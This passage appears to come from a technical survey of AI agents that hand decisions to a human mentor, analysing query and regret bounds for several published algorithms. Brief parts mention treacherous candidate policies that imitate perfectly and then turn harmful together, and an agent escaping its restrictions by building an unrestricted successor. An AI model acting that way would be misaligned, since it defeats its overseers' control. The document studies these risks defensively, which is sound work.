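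Theorem 2 also addresses a concern about malign candidates. In the comments on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Evan Hubinger imagined a group of them that imitate the person perfectly until the true candidate has no influence left, then all turn harmful at once. Cohen replied that this never happens if α is low enough. Candidates that predict exactly as well as the true one never gain weight relative to it. If α is too high, though, the group may outweigh the true candidate from the start.

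The designers therefore have to guess w before they can choose α. The paper recommends setting α a few orders of magnitude below w but gives no general way to estimate w, which depends on how the designers wrote the prior. If they guess too high, the theorem may guarantee nothing, and if they guess too low, the assistant asks more questions than it needs to.

Bengio and colleagues tested the α rule in a small game. An agent chose among ten actions for up to 25 turns, and any reward above a threshold caused an explosion. A filter blocked any action that looked too dangerous according to at least one of the theories that passed the α test. Over 10,000 games, an α near 0 made the filter block almost everything, so there were few explosions and little reward. An α near 1 let most actions through, and explosions were frequent. The agent had no mentor, so the game ended if the filter blocked all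 ten actions. The filter overestimated the danger more often than the theory guarantees. With a large α, however, it usually underestimated the danger of actions that had a 50% chance of causing an explosion, and did better on less dangerous ones.

Even when the truth never drops out, the proven protection against bad outcomes is weak. The imitator can raise the probability of an action by a factor of 1 + θ at each step, and these factors multiply over a long sequence. Cohen and colleagues prove that an event stays unlikely if it would have been sufficiently unlikely with the manager in charge throughout. For a thousand late-delivery letters with two candidates and α at 0.01, its probability under the manager would have to be below about 10⁻²¹⁰⁰⁰. Above that, the proven limit on the event's probability exceeds 100%, so it guarantees nothing. Only events that the manager would never cause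 get a strong guarantee, because their probability stays at zero.

This theorem also assumes that the world responds to an action the same way whether the assistant or the manager chose it. A client who gets angry on learning that software wrote the reply would break that assumption.

Christiano asked whether the imitator could keep the probability of a catastrophe within a small factor of the human's. Cohen thought it could but had no proof. In the comments on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Cohen gave a 75% chance that the weakness was in the proof technique rather than the algorithm.

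### A travel agency with half a million candidates

The toy travel agency is the paper's only experiment, and its results suggest that the algorithm performs far better than its bound guarantees. The imitator takes over from a travel agent with three clients. When a client wants a restaurant, the agent answers four yes-or-no questions about whether it should have plenty of vegetarian dishes, a Michelin star, unfamiliar local specialities and a photogenic look. For each client and question, the agent says yes with a fixed probability of one third, two thirds or one. There are 12 such probabilities, so the list has 3¹² = 531,441 candidates, including one that is exactly right, and all are equally likely at the start.

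A client quits when the recommendations so far fit some other set of tastes more than 100 times better than the client's own. A client who always wants a Michelin star quits after a single recommendation without one. The 20 runs used an α of 10⁻¹⁴ and averaged 487 ± 53 queries in 32,768 steps, and no client ever quit.

In one run reported in the paper, the odds in favour of the leading answer to each question about the second client were more than 200,000 to one after 1,000 steps. Because α was so small, many alternatives still passed the test. For one combination of answers, the leading candidate gave a probability of 22%, while others gave between 11% and 44%, so the imitator used 11%. Repeating the calculation for all 16 combinations shows that it would still have asked about 63% of this client's requests. Most of its questions at this stage served to rule out possibilities it already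 considered extremely unlikely.

There are 17 actions, counting the option of doing nothing when no client has a request. With these values,

$$S = 17 \times 10^{42} \times (24 \times 531{,}441 + 12) \approx 2 \times 10^{50}.$$

The resulting limit on expected queries over 32,768 steps is about 6 × 10¹⁹, or nearly 2 × 10¹⁵ for every step. It drops below one query per step only after 2 × 10⁵⁰ steps, which would take about 7 × 10³³ years at a billion steps a second. The theorem proves that the questions eventually become rare, but it gives the travel agency no usable budget for them. A less cautious α doesn't change this:

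| α | Highest chance that the true policy ever drops out | S |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹⁴ | 0.0000005% | 2 × 10⁵⁰ |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.005% | 2 × 10³⁸ |
| 10⁻⁸ | 0.5% | 2 × 10³² |

The actual number of questions probably depends much less on α. In an environment like this one, each answer tends to shrink the weight of a wrong candidate by some factor, so the number of answers needed to bring it below α grows roughly with the logarithm of 1/α. Going from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻¹⁴ would then less than double the number of questions, while S grows by a factor of 10¹⁸. Extra safety may therefore require relatively few additional questions in practice, even though the theorem allows for a very large number.

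However, the experiment is an easy case because the same three kinds of request keep coming back, the clients' tastes never change, and candidates that disagree about a taste differ by at least a third. The imitator never meets the small or rare disagreements that make the number of questions grow without limit. One such setting can show that the bound is loose, but not how many questions the imitator would ask about a real firm's letters.

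### Starting from demonstrations

Cohen and colleagues suggest a way to reduce the dependence on the prior. The manager first answers N letters in a row while the assistant only watches, and the posterior after those letters becomes the new prior. If half the weight is on candidates that confidently predict the wrong answer to a letter, seeing the manager's answer nearly doubles the weight of the truth. Ten such letters could raise that weight about a thousandfold. The method works badly if most candidates behave almost identically during the first N letters, as competent treacherous candidates would.

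Pre-training could save many questions, but it can't make the bound tight enough to be useful. Suppose it raises the true policy's weight in the travel agency from one in 531,441 to one half, and the designers then set α to 0.005 for a failure rate of at most 1%. S falls by 40 orders of magnitude, to about 8 billion, which is still far more than the 32,768 steps of the experiment. Because w cannot exceed one, S is always at least 36|A|/α³. The assistant at the laboratory supplier has four actions besides asking, so with α at 0.01, its limit stays above one query per letter for the first 144 million letters, even if pre-training has made it almost certain of the manager's policy.

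Nobody can run the imitator on a realistic list of candidates either. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* calls this intractable and finding a practical approximation an open question. A group of separately trained models could stand in for the candidates that pass the α test, but the paper expresses reluctance to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the group covers every relevant possibility. Hubinger made the related point in 2021 that most of the danger lies in how the usual training of neural networks differs from ideal Bayesian updating.

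*Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) proposes an imitator that checks its actions against a small set of "validator" policies. This set doesn't grow with the length of the task or the number of candidates. By contrast, up to 10¹⁴ candidates could pass the α test with the travel agency's settings if the list were long enough. But the paper's imitator stops when it can't act reliably, instead of asking and learning from the answer. It also needs records of the situations that the expert meets in the new environment.

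### When the manager is not on the list

All of these guarantees require realizability. When the manager is not among the imitator's candidates, Cohen and colleagues hope that if the closest candidate makes certain bad events unlikely, the imitator will too, but they leave this case to future research. In work on other kinds of imitation, *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* studies a learner that can ask an expert how good particular actions are, and finds that realizability largely determines whether the learner can use the answers effectively. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) calls the assumption impractical and does without it, but only for tasks of a fixed length.

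Demonstrations can also be much less informative without it. *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?* (2026) considers an expert who usually takes an action that the learner can't. If the manager settles 99 complaints in 100 by telephone and the assistant can only write, only one demonstration in 100 shows the assistant what to do. The paper proves that, in the worst case, the number of demonstrations needed grows in proportion to how rare these useful demonstrations are. Even if one of 1,024 candidates is perfect for the job, 6,900 demonstrations could leave the assistant short by about a tenth of the maximum reward, ignoring constant factors.

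Realizability can also fail without affecting the number of questions. Suppose the manager grants 60% of refunds for late deliveries, but the assistant's only candidates are a lenient one that grants 90% and a strict one that grants 30%. With α at 0.01, one of the two fails the test after about a dozen answers on average, and the assistant stops asking. The lenient one fails more often, and when it does, the assistant grants 30% of refunds from then on, half as many as the manager would. The firm couldn't tell from the query rate alone that the assistant had learned the wrong policy.

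## Agents that pursue reward and sometimes hand over to a mentor

An imitator asks when it can't tell what the manager would do. That rule doesn't suit an assistant that pursues reward, such as the profit the firm makes on each letter, because it might do better than the manager. In Cohen and Hutter's example, one action earns a reward of 1 and the other 1/2, but the mentor picks between them by tossing a fair coin. A perfect imitator would toss the coin forever. They prove that their agent takes the better action more than half the time in the long run.

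An assistant that pursues reward has to predict how clients will react as well as what the manager will do. It might hand over a letter because the manager could earn more reward than it would, or because its own plan could go badly, and judging either requires both predictions. For example, it may know that the manager always refunds late deliveries without knowing whether a discount would keep the client just as happy. Realizability is therefore a stronger assumption here, because the assistant's list of possible worlds must also include the real one.

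### Asking whether an action is safe

In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy (2019) designed an agent that hands over when its next action might lead into a *trap*, a situation that permanently lowers the reward it can earn. The mentor, whom Kosoy calls the advisor, must never enter a trap and must take the best long-term action with a probability above some minimum ε. An earlier version of the setting also required the advisor to favour the best action over every other, but *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* (2017) dropped that requirement.

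With ε at 0.1, the manager may choose the best action just over one time in ten, as long as its other choices are never ruinous. Kosoy measures regret against the best possible policy, so an assistant that always asked such a manager could have large regret. The assistant has to learn which actions are safe, then choose better among them than the manager does.

The agent starts with N hypotheses, each describing both how the world responds and what the manager tends to do. At the start of each stretch of many decisions, it draws one hypothesis at random, in proportion to its current probability, and follows the best plan under that hypothesis. Before each action, it checks whether any remaining hypothesis implies that the manager would never take that action in that situation. If one does, the action might be a trap, so the agent asks for help. It also drops any hypothesis whose probability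 falls below a threshold η, because otherwise one far-fetched hypothesis could keep it asking indefinitely.

Suppose the assistant wants to offer a discount, and some hypotheses imply that the manager never offers one for this kind of complaint. If the manager then does so, the assistant can rule those hypotheses out. If the manager grants a refund instead, they become slightly more likely. Kosoy proves that each query yields, on average, an amount of information at least proportional to ηε. The assistant starts with only ln N to learn, so the expected number of queries is at most about

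$$\frac{\ln N}{\eta\,\varepsilon},$$

leaving out a constant. The logarithm looks promising, but η has to be small enough that the agent doesn't drop the true hypothesis. The chance of that is at most η(N − 1). With 1,024 hypotheses and a 1% limit on this risk, η is about one in 100,000. If ε is 0.1, the formula then gives about 7 million queries. Keeping the truth on the list has brought back the factor of N that the logarithm seemed to remove.

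The bound on regret is informative only over an even longer horizon. Kosoy's agent discounts the future by a factor γ per decision, so rewards beyond roughly the next 1/(1 − γ) decisions count for little. This number is its *effective horizon*, which is 100 letters when γ is 0.99. If the designers lower η suitably as the effective horizon grows, the bound on queries grows only as the fourth root of the horizon, so a horizon 10,000 times as long raises the bound tenfold. But with 1,024 hypotheses, four actions and ε at 0.1, the regret bound that holds for every hypothesis guarantees nothing until the effective horizon exceeds about 10²⁰ letters, again leaving out a constant.

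The proof also requires a finite number of situations, which the agent can recognise when they recur. But the firm hardly ever receives the same letter twice, and even an identical letter may need a different reply after a lawsuit. Cohen and Hutter built their agent for worlds like the firm's, where situations may not repeat.

### Asking when the manager might do better

Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent ranks its models of the world by probability and keeps just enough of the top ones to cover a share β of its total belief, such as 95%. It judges each plan by the worst result that any of these models predicts, and chooses the plan whose worst result is best.

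To decide whether to ask, it draws one model of the world and one model of the manager at random from its beliefs, and calculates how much reward that manager would earn in that world. It asks if

$$X > Y + Z,$$

where X is the value for the sampled manager, Y is the worst-case value of the agent's own plan, and Z is a random positive number. Values run from 0 to 1, and one permitted choice draws Z evenly from 0 to 2. If X is 0.8 and Y is 0.5, the assistant asks when Z is below 0.3, which happens 15% of the time. If its own worst case improves to 0.75, that falls to 2.5%. The agent also asks whenever Y is zero, because every plan then has a worst case of no reward at all. The proof assumes that real rewards always stay above some positive minimum, so this happens only a finite number of times.

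As evidence accumulates, the leading models' predictions about the results of the agent's own plan converge. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's value then at least approaches the mentor's, and that the probability of a query tends to zero. They don't show how quickly this happens, and they knew of no finite performance bounds for agents in such general worlds, except on how well an agent predicts the results of its own behaviour.

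Pessimism also limits the harm from events that nobody thought to forbid. For any event that is simple enough to compute, the agent's list includes a model that matches the real world until the event happens and then gives zero reward forever. While that model is among the leading ones, the agent won't be the first to cause the event. Keeping it there requires a very high β. If the true world has a prior weight of 1/1,024 and the disaster model has a millionth of that, a 99% guarantee requires β to be within about 10⁻¹¹ of 1. A higher β lets in more models, which can lower Y but not raise it, so an agent with the same beliefs asks for help at least as often.

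In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat*, Cohen and colleagues propose another agent, called Mentee, which is more likely to hand over to the manager the more it expects to learn from doing so. It estimates how much its beliefs about the manager and the world would change if the manager handled the next letter, the next two, the next three and so on. Its prior has finite uncertainty, so it can learn only a limited amount, and the probability that it asks tends to zero. Over time, its performance approaches or exceeds the manager's.

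The proof gives little indication of how fast this happens. For hand-overs lasting m decisions, it bounds the sum of their probabilities, each raised to the power m + 1. This is similar to the imitator's bound on cubes, but it weakens as m rises. The sum of the probabilities themselves can grow no faster than $T^{1/2}$ for hand-overs lasting one decision, but the limit rises to $T^{10/11}$ for those lasting ten.

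Cohen and colleagues tested Mentee on a 10 × 10 grid with walls, dispensers that gave a reward of 1 three-quarters of the time, and traps that took away 30 points at every step forever. The mentor avoided the traps but otherwise moved at random. Mentee had 15 hypotheses about how the mentor acted in each cell, or 15¹⁰⁰ possible policies for the whole grid. The calculation was still feasible because Mentee could learn about each cell separately.

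Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee earned more reward than its mentor and more than three agents that explored on their own until they fell into traps. It handed over to the mentor on 6.7% of steps (± 2.5 points), and the probability of handing over fell slowly. The experiment shows that a mentor can be useful without being good at the task. However, only the hand-overs are safe by design. When Mentee acts alone, it maximises expected reward, and Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that it could still destroy itself by generalising badly.

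### Golden Handcuffs

In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) replace worst-case planning with a simpler form of pessimism and prove how fast the agent's reliance on mentors declines. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's models also allow a reward of −L, where L is a large number that the designers choose. After many letters with ordinary rewards, the assistant expects such rewards to continue. It then has little to gain from trying something new, which might bring a reward of −L.

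The agent follows its own best plan unless one of two triggers hands control to a mentor. The *safety trigger* fires when the expected value of that plan is −1 or lower, and a mentor then chooses the next action. Suppose the agent expects to receive −L forever with probability p, and perfect rewards otherwise. Its plan then has an expected value of 1 − (L + 1)p, so the trigger fires when p reaches 2/(L + 1), which is 0.2% if L is 999.

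The *random trigger* makes sure the agent learns what its mentors can do. At step t it fires with probability $t^{-1/3}$, unless a mentor is already in charge. The agent then picks one of its mentors at random, using preset odds, and that mentor takes every action for the next

$$H(t) = \frac{\ln t}{6(1-\gamma)}$$

steps. Ebtekar and Cohen call this a rollout. A single action wouldn't be enough, because the manager may be carrying out a plan that pays off only many letters later. At letter 1,000,000 with γ at 0.99, a rollout lasts 230 letters, and rewards beyond that point make up only about 10% of what the agent cares about.

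Because these rollouts are long, the manager does most of the work for a very long time. Near letter 1,000,000, the random trigger fires with probability 1%, so the assistant handles about 99 letters between rollouts, and then the manager handles 230. The assistant hands over only once in about 330 letters, but the manager decides 70% of those letters. The manager decides about three-quarters of the first million letters, and the share falls below half only around letter 23 million, which would take more than 60 years to reach at a thousand letters a day.

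The manager's share of decisions from the random trigger alone depends heavily on how far ahead the agent looks:

| Near step | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁶ | 19% | 70% | 96% |
| 10⁹ | 3% | 26% | 78% |
| 10¹² | 0.5% | 4% | 32% |

Lowering the probability faster would spare the manager but weaken the regret bound. Let $V_t$ be the agent's value at step t, and $V_t^*$ the value of the best mentor that the agent picks with probability at least q, or of the agent itself if that is higher. If w is the prior weight of the true environment and h is the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), then

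$$\begin{aligned}\mathbb{E}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(V_t^*-V_t)^2 \le{}& T^{2/3}\left[\frac{h\ln T}{4} + \frac{4(L+2)^2}{q^2}\ln\frac{1}{w} + 6(L+1)^2\right] \\ &+ 4h^2(L+1)^2\left[3T^{1/3} + 2hL\ln\frac{1}{w}\right].\end{aligned}$$

The ln T term is the loss from the rollouts. The q term comes from what the agent hasn't yet learned about its mentors, and it is larger when rollouts are rarer. If the trigger's probability were $t^{-a}$, these terms would grow roughly as $T^{1-a}$ and $T^{2a}$, which grow at the same rate when a = 1/3. With a = 1/2, the manager would decide about 19% of letters near the millionth, but the q term would grow in proportion to T, so the bound would guarantee nothing.

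The bound is very loose at any realistic scale. Values lie between 0 and 1, so the sum on the left cannot exceed T, and the bound is informative only when the right-hand side is below T. With one mentor, L at 999, γ at 0.99 and w at 1/1,024, that happens only after about 4 × 10²² letters.

It also measures the forgiving kind of regret, which compares the agent at each step with a mentor who takes over from the agent's current position, so clients already lost don't count. The guarantees for the pessimistic agent and Mentee use the same comparison, whereas Kosoy's counts all losses since the start. Because forgiving regret ignores past losses, Ebtekar and Cohen need a separate safety result, which comes from the other trigger.

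### How often the safety trigger fires

The expected number of steps on which the safety trigger's condition holds, over the agent's whole life, is at most

$$\frac{L}{1-\gamma}\ln\frac{1}{w}.$$

In the proof, each firing is a false alarm. The value of the agent's plan falls to −1 only if the agent assigns a discounted average probability of at least 1/L to future rewards being negative or stopping altogether. Real rewards are never negative and never stop, so every such prediction counts against the models that made it. The true model loses nothing, and the total probability that the agent can assign to these false predictions is limited by the logarithm of 1/w.

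With L at 999, γ at 0.99 and the prior weight w at 1/1,024, the limit is about 690,000 firings. Halving w adds about 69,000 firings to this limit, but it would multiply the imitator's bound by at least 16. The limit grows with the logarithm of 1/w, which is the kind of dependence Christiano hoped for in 2021, but here w is the prior weight of a model of the world, not of a person.

The difficulty is L. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent will never be the first to cause an event if

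$$L \ge 2^{K+C},$$

where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises the event, and C is a fixed constant. Each extra bit doubles the L required, and with it the limit on firings. To cover a disaster that takes 100 bits to describe, L must be at least 2¹⁰⁰ even if C is zero. The limit in the example then rises to about 9 × 10³² firings. The logarithm keeps the cost of a poor prior down, but the cost of protection against complicated disasters is exponential.

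A larger L also means that the agent needs more precedents before it acts on its own. If L is 1,000 times the minimum for some event, mentors must have caused at least the first 36 occurrences. This requirement makes sense for lawsuits, but the theorem applies to good events as well as harmful ones, so it would also stop the assistant from being the first to try a better way of settling complaints. Ebtekar and Cohen suggest that more adventurous mentors might help, if someone can establish that such mentors are safe.

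The safety result depends on mentors never causing the disaster themselves, even when they take over a situation the agent created. It doesn't rule out the agent building a successor without the same restrictions, which a mentor who takes over later may be unable to stop. The agent also can't be computed exactly, and Ebtekar and Cohen report no experiments, so nobody knows how often an approximation would hand over to a mentor in practice.

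### Scheduled decline and earned decline

The two triggers come to fire less often for different reasons. The safety trigger stops firing because experience has made the agent confident that its plan won't end badly. The random trigger follows a fixed schedule, because its designers wrote $t^{-1/3}$ into the program. Near the millionth letter, it would still give the manager 70% of letters, whether the assistant had known everything about the firm and its manager from the first day or had learned nothing by then.

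A better model would therefore not change the random trigger's schedule. It would lower the limit on the number of safety firings, for example by nine-tenths if the prior weight of the true environment rose from 1/1,024 to 1/2.

The same is true if the work changes, for example if the firm moves the assistant from refunds to supply contracts at letter one billion. Mentee may have more to learn from the manager, and the pessimistic agent's worst case may become much worse, so both can start asking more. The Golden Handcuffs agent's random trigger keeps falling from 26%, and only its safety trigger can respond to the change. If this agent hands over less often, the manager would have to check which trigger the hand-overs came from before concluding that the agent has become more competent.

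Still, a schedule has an advantage when the agent is wrong. An imitator that has discarded the manager's true policy may never ask again, however badly it does. The random trigger keeps firing whatever the agent believes, so the agent keeps gathering evidence about the mentors. But a fixed schedule can miss rare situations, as Cohen and colleagues point out about agents that explore at random with a falling probability. If a certain kind of contract arrives only a few times in a million letters, the random trigger may almost never be active when one arrives. Such rare mistakes hardly affect the regret bound.

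### Questions asked before the work begins

In *Ask to Learn* (Zhang, Niu and colleagues, 2026), the learner asks its questions before it acts in the world, so the number of queries has a different meaning. It starts with a fixed set of records and can query a simulator, choosing a situation and a stage of the task each time. A collaborator with a fixed policy, which may be far from optimal, picks the action, and the simulator returns the reward and the next situation. In the firm's case, the assistant would study old correspondence, then ask how the manager would answer an imagined letter and what the client would do next.

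Zhang and colleagues bound the number of such questions the learner needs to find, with high probability, a policy within a chosen distance of the best one. They prove a lower limit that applies to any method as the permitted chance of failure shrinks, and they give an algorithm that nearly matches a close approximation of that limit under suitable conditions. The algorithm asks about situations that would settle which of the remaining policies is better, even if the records cover other situations less well. In three artificial environments and a simulation based on drug responses, it needed 3 to 22 times fewer questions than methods that spread their questions evenly or aimed them at gaps in the records.

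These results suggest that a firm with an accurate simulator could have an agent ask some of its questions in simulation, where mistakes do no harm, if the task has a fixed number of steps and a finite list of situations. They don't limit how often the agent asks while it works. If the collaborator never takes a certain action in some situation, no number of queries will reveal what would follow from it, and the learner has only its old records to go on. For example, an assistant whose manager has never sued a supplier couldn't learn from queries whether suing would be worthwhile.

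## Asking whenever a situation looks unfamiliar

The agents in the last two sections decide whether to ask by weighing a list of hypotheses, and nobody can do that calculation for a realistic list. To avoid it, Plaut and colleagues' agent compares each new situation with those it has already had answers about, and asks if none of them is similar enough. The assistant handles a letter about late beakers because it resembles many earlier ones, but it asks the manager about a letter from a customs office if that resembles none of them.

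The first paper, by Plaut, Zhu and Russell, shows that such an agent can avoid disaster almost as well as its mentor while asking about a shrinking share of its decisions. The second, which they wrote with Liévano-Karim, lowers the number of questions and extends the result to earning reward. Unlike Kosoy's agent, these agents don't need situations to recur exactly.

### How far an old answer carries

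Both papers describe a situation by n numbers, which makes it a point in n-dimensional space. The distance between two points measures how different the situations are. Let μ(s, a) be the probability of avoiding disaster when the agent takes action a in situation s, and let $\pi^m(s)$ be the mentor's action there. The central assumption, *local generalization*, is that some constant L satisfies

$$|\mu(s, \pi^m(s)) - \mu(s, \pi^m(s'))| \le L\,\|s - s'\|$$

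for every pair of situations s and s′. The left side compares what the mentor would do now with what the mentor did in the other situation. If L is 0.5 and two letters are 0.02 apart, reusing the answer to one for the other changes the chance of avoiding disaster by at most one percentage point.

Plaut and colleagues give the example of spots on an X-ray. A 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot probably carry similar cancer risks, so a doctor's decision about one is a good guide to the other. If the risk jumped for any spot over 3 mm, the assumption might fail for an encoding that records size in millimetres, and a better encoding would place the two spots far apart. The agent needs to know how far a new situation is from the nearest relevant one it has asked about, but it doesn't need to know the encoding or L.

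Local generalization requires only that treating a letter like a similar one would do little harm. The manager can still answer the two differently. A manager who refunds claims up to £500 wouldn't refund one for £501, but refunding it would do little harm. The assumption excludes cases like the client with the private agreement, if that client's letters look like everyone else's and an ordinary reply would be ruinous. To satisfy the assumption, the encoding would have to place the clients far apart, and the assistant would then have to ask about each of them, as it did when it was crossing off rules.

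Some assumption of this kind is necessary. If every departure from the manager's action were fatal, the agent would have to avoid every mistake, and the first paper proves that a sublinear number of queries can't guarantee that, even when the manager's policy comes from a fairly simple class.

### Propose, check, then act or ask

The agent combines an ordinary learning algorithm, which works well when mistakes are cheap, with a check for unfamiliar situations. For each letter:

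1. The default learner proposes an action.
2. The assistant searches its stored precedents for the nearest letter on which the manager chose that same action.
3. If that letter is more than a distance ε away, or there is no such letter, the assistant asks the manager, follows the answer and stores it as a precedent.
4. Otherwise, it takes the proposed action.

The assistant also asks about each letter, familiar or not, with a small fixed probability. These answers train the default learner.

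Suppose claims run from 0 to 1, where 1 is £1,000, and ε is 0.05. The manager has refunded claims of 0.20 and 0.60 and refused one of 0.90. A claim of 0.62 arrives. If the learner proposes a refund, the nearest refunded claim is only 0.02 away, so the assistant pays. If it proposes a refusal, the nearest refused claim is 0.28 away, so the assistant asks. Whether a claim counts as familiar can therefore depend on the proposed action.

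In the second paper's concrete version, the agent gives each candidate policy a weight and proposes an action by a weighted random vote. When a random question shows that a policy was wrong, the agent divides its weight by about 2.7, relative to the policies that were right. The agent uses these answers only to adjust the weights, so if it asks a random question about a familiar letter, it still takes the action it had already proposed. This simplifies the proof, although a real assistant would presumably do what the manager had just said.

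### From few mistakes to little harm

Plaut and colleagues prove their guarantee with three *reductions*, each of which turns an algorithm for an easier problem into one for a harder problem.

The analysis starts with a learner that guesses the manager's answer to each letter and then sees the actual answer. If the manager's policy is on the learner's list, the number of mistakes depends on how rich the list is. One measure of this is the *VC dimension*, the size of the largest set of letters for which every combination of refunds and refusals matches some policy on the list. It is 10 for the rules that refund some of ten kinds of letter. It is only 1 for refund limits, because a limit can refund or refuse a £100 claim, but no limit refunds a £200 claim while refusing the £100 one.

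An opponent who chooses the letters can force mistakes forever, even when the VC dimension is small. If the limit can be any fraction of a penny, the opponent can keep placing claims in the middle of the range still in doubt, so the Littlestone dimension is infinite. The theorem therefore requires either a finite Littlestone dimension or *smoothness*. Letters are σ-smooth if no group of them is ever more than 1/σ times as likely as under some fixed baseline distribution. With σ at 0.1 and a baseline that spreads claims evenly from £0 to £1,000, a range one pound wide can receive at most 1% of the probability. The opponent can still favour some letters, but can't put them all near the limit.

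For a list with VC dimension d, the learner then makes roughly d log T + 1/σ mistakes in T letters. Under the first reduction, it sees only a random sample of about k answers. The sample is representative, so the learner's total mistakes are about T/k times its mistakes on the sample. For example, about 10 mistakes on 31,600 sampled letters imply about 330 in a million letters.

The second reduction adds the check for unfamiliar letters. The assistant acts alone only if it has a precedent for the same action within ε, so local generalization limits the harm from any mistake to Lε. With ε = 0.001 and L = 1, 330 mistakes add at most 33 percentage points to the probability of disaster. This is a poor guarantee for a million letters, but it improves as T grows, because the designers can reduce ε faster than the number of mistakes rises. Ignoring constants, and with n = d = 1, the limit falls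 to one percentage point at about 3 × 10¹³ letters.

The third reduction extends the result from avoiding disaster to earning reward, without changing the algorithm. The assistant never observes rewards or disasters and learns only from the manager's answers, so it behaves the same way whatever counts as a disaster. The guarantee therefore covers every definition of disaster that satisfies local generalization. Plaut and colleagues choose definitions that track whether the assistant ends up in different situations from the manager. If the limit on added risk is 1%, and the firm's largest client would still be there at letter 500,000 with probability 99% under the manager, that probability is at least 98% under the assistant.

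If the rewards also satisfy local generalization, the total loss of reward is therefore at most T + 1 times the limit on added risk. Otherwise, the loss is only slightly larger. The limit on added risk tends to zero as T grows, so the average loss per letter does too. This loss is regret in the demanding sense, which includes clients lost early on.

Smoothness is a stronger requirement here, because the agent's own actions influence which situation comes next. If offering a replacement nearly always gets the same short acceptance, the next letter may be too predictable to be smooth. The theorem then requires a finite Littlestone dimension instead, and the refund limit with fractions of a penny doesn't have one.

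### Why the questions run out

The number of questions about unfamiliar letters is limited because only so many points fit in a bounded region if each must be more than ε from all the others. If ε is 0.001, about a thousand points fit on a line of length 1, and about a million fit in a square with sides of length 1. In n dimensions, the number grows as $1/\varepsilon^n$.

Plaut and colleagues point out that the assistant may ask about letters that are within ε of each other. Suppose the learner wrongly proposes refusing a 0.62 claim, the assistant asks, and the manager grants a refund. If the learner then proposes refusing a 0.621 claim, the assistant has to ask again, because the new precedent supports a refund, not a refusal.

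The proof therefore separates the questions by whether the learner's proposal was right. Questions that follow a wrong proposal can't outnumber the learner's mistakes, which already have a limit. If the assistant asked about two letters for which the learner had correctly proposed a refund, those letters must be more than ε apart. Otherwise the earlier one would have served as a precedent, and the assistant wouldn't have asked about the later one. The geometric limit therefore applies to these letters, and the same argument works for each of the other actions.

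Leaving out constants and the quantities that describe the policy class, the total number of questions is at most about

$$k + \frac{T}{k} + \frac{|A|\,D^n}{\varepsilon^n},$$

where |A| is the number of actions and D is the greatest distance between any two situations the agent meets. The three terms count random questions, questions after a wrong proposal, and questions after a right one. D has to stay under control, which is a difficulty for tasks that keep changing.

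The second paper sets $\varepsilon = T^{-1/(n+1)}$ and $k = T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$. For $n = 1$ and a million letters, this allows about 31,600 random questions and about 1,000 questions per action about unfamiliar letters. Most of the questions the theorem allows are random, even though the agent is designed mainly to ask when a situation looks unfamiliar.

### What each extra dimension costs

The first paper's bound on total queries grows as $T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$, and the second's as $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$. The second is lower because its learner performs better with a small sample of answers. Halving the rate of random questions quadruples the bound on mistakes in the first paper but, apart from logarithmic factors, only doubles it in the second.

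Both exponents approach 1 as n rises, so the query rate falls extremely slowly when a situation takes many numbers to describe. Without constants, the bounds give:

| Dimension n | Query rate at T = 10⁶, first paper | Query rate at T = 10⁶, second paper | T for a 1% rate, first paper | T for a 1% rate, second paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 3.2% | 10¹² | 10⁸ |
| 2 | 25% | 10% | 10²⁰ | 10¹² |
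| 10 | 72% | 53% | 10⁸⁴ | 10⁴⁴ |
| 100 | 97% | 93% | 10⁸⁰⁴ | 10⁴⁰⁴ |

An assistant that handled a thousand letters a day would need about 270 years to reach 10⁸ letters. At a billion letters a second, reaching 10⁴⁴ would take about 3 × 10²⁷ years. In ten dimensions, the proof's limit on well-separated letters is larger still, because it includes a further constant factor of about 1,100 for each action. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds are "only barely sublinear" when n is large. They expect that an initial set of recorded answers could improve the bounds considerably, because the agent would no longer have to cover the whole space with its own questions.

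The dependence on dimension also makes local generalization harder to satisfy. Two letters with nearly the same wording may need different replies if one client is suing the firm, so the encoding should record lawsuits. But that adds a dimension, and going from one dimension to two raises the horizon for a 1% query rate from 10⁸ to 10¹². The alternative is to stretch an existing scale, for example so that 3 mm and 3.1 mm spots are far apart. This increases D, and the limit on questions about unfamiliar situations grows as $D^n$. Stretching every scale tenfold raises that limit by a factor of ten in one dimension and by a factor of ten billion in ten dimensions.

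For the one-dimensional case, the first paper includes a simpler algorithm whose bound has no hidden constants, so it can give usable numbers. The algorithm divides the range of claims into equal buckets, asks about the first claim in each bucket and reuses the answer for later ones. Once a bucket has handled a set number of claims, the algorithm splits it in half and asks again as needed. Suppose the manager has a single refund limit and L is 1 on the scale from 0 to 1. With 20,000 buckets that each split after 50 claims, the assistant asks about at most 100,000 of a million letters, or 10%, and adds at most one percentage point to the risk of disaster. With 100 million letters and 200,000 buckets, it asks about at most 1% of letters, and the added risk is still at most one percentage point.

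This algorithm needs no list of policies and no smoothness, so it allows an opponent to choose every claim. *Minimizing Human Intervention in Online Classification* (Réveillard, Saketos and colleagues, 2025) notes that an opponent can search for the boundary between two answers, so that an agent must either ask about nearly every case or keep making errors. The results differ because the paper counts every wrong answer equally, whereas under local generalization, errors close to the boundary do almost no harm.

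Réveillard and colleagues' own method can spare an agent many questions when letters arrive independently from one distribution and each answer applies to a convex region, meaning one that contains the straight line between any two of its points. If the manager has refunded claims of £200 and £600, the agent can refund everything in between without asking. It asks only when a letter lies outside all the regions it has mapped, and it never makes a mistake. Réveillard and colleagues prove that the combined penalty for questions and errors grows only as $(\log T)^n$ for $T$ letters in $n$ dimensions. Ignoring constants, that is about 14 for a million letters in one dimension and about 500,000 in five. In six dimensions it exceeds a million, so the agent could ask about every letter and still stay within the bound.

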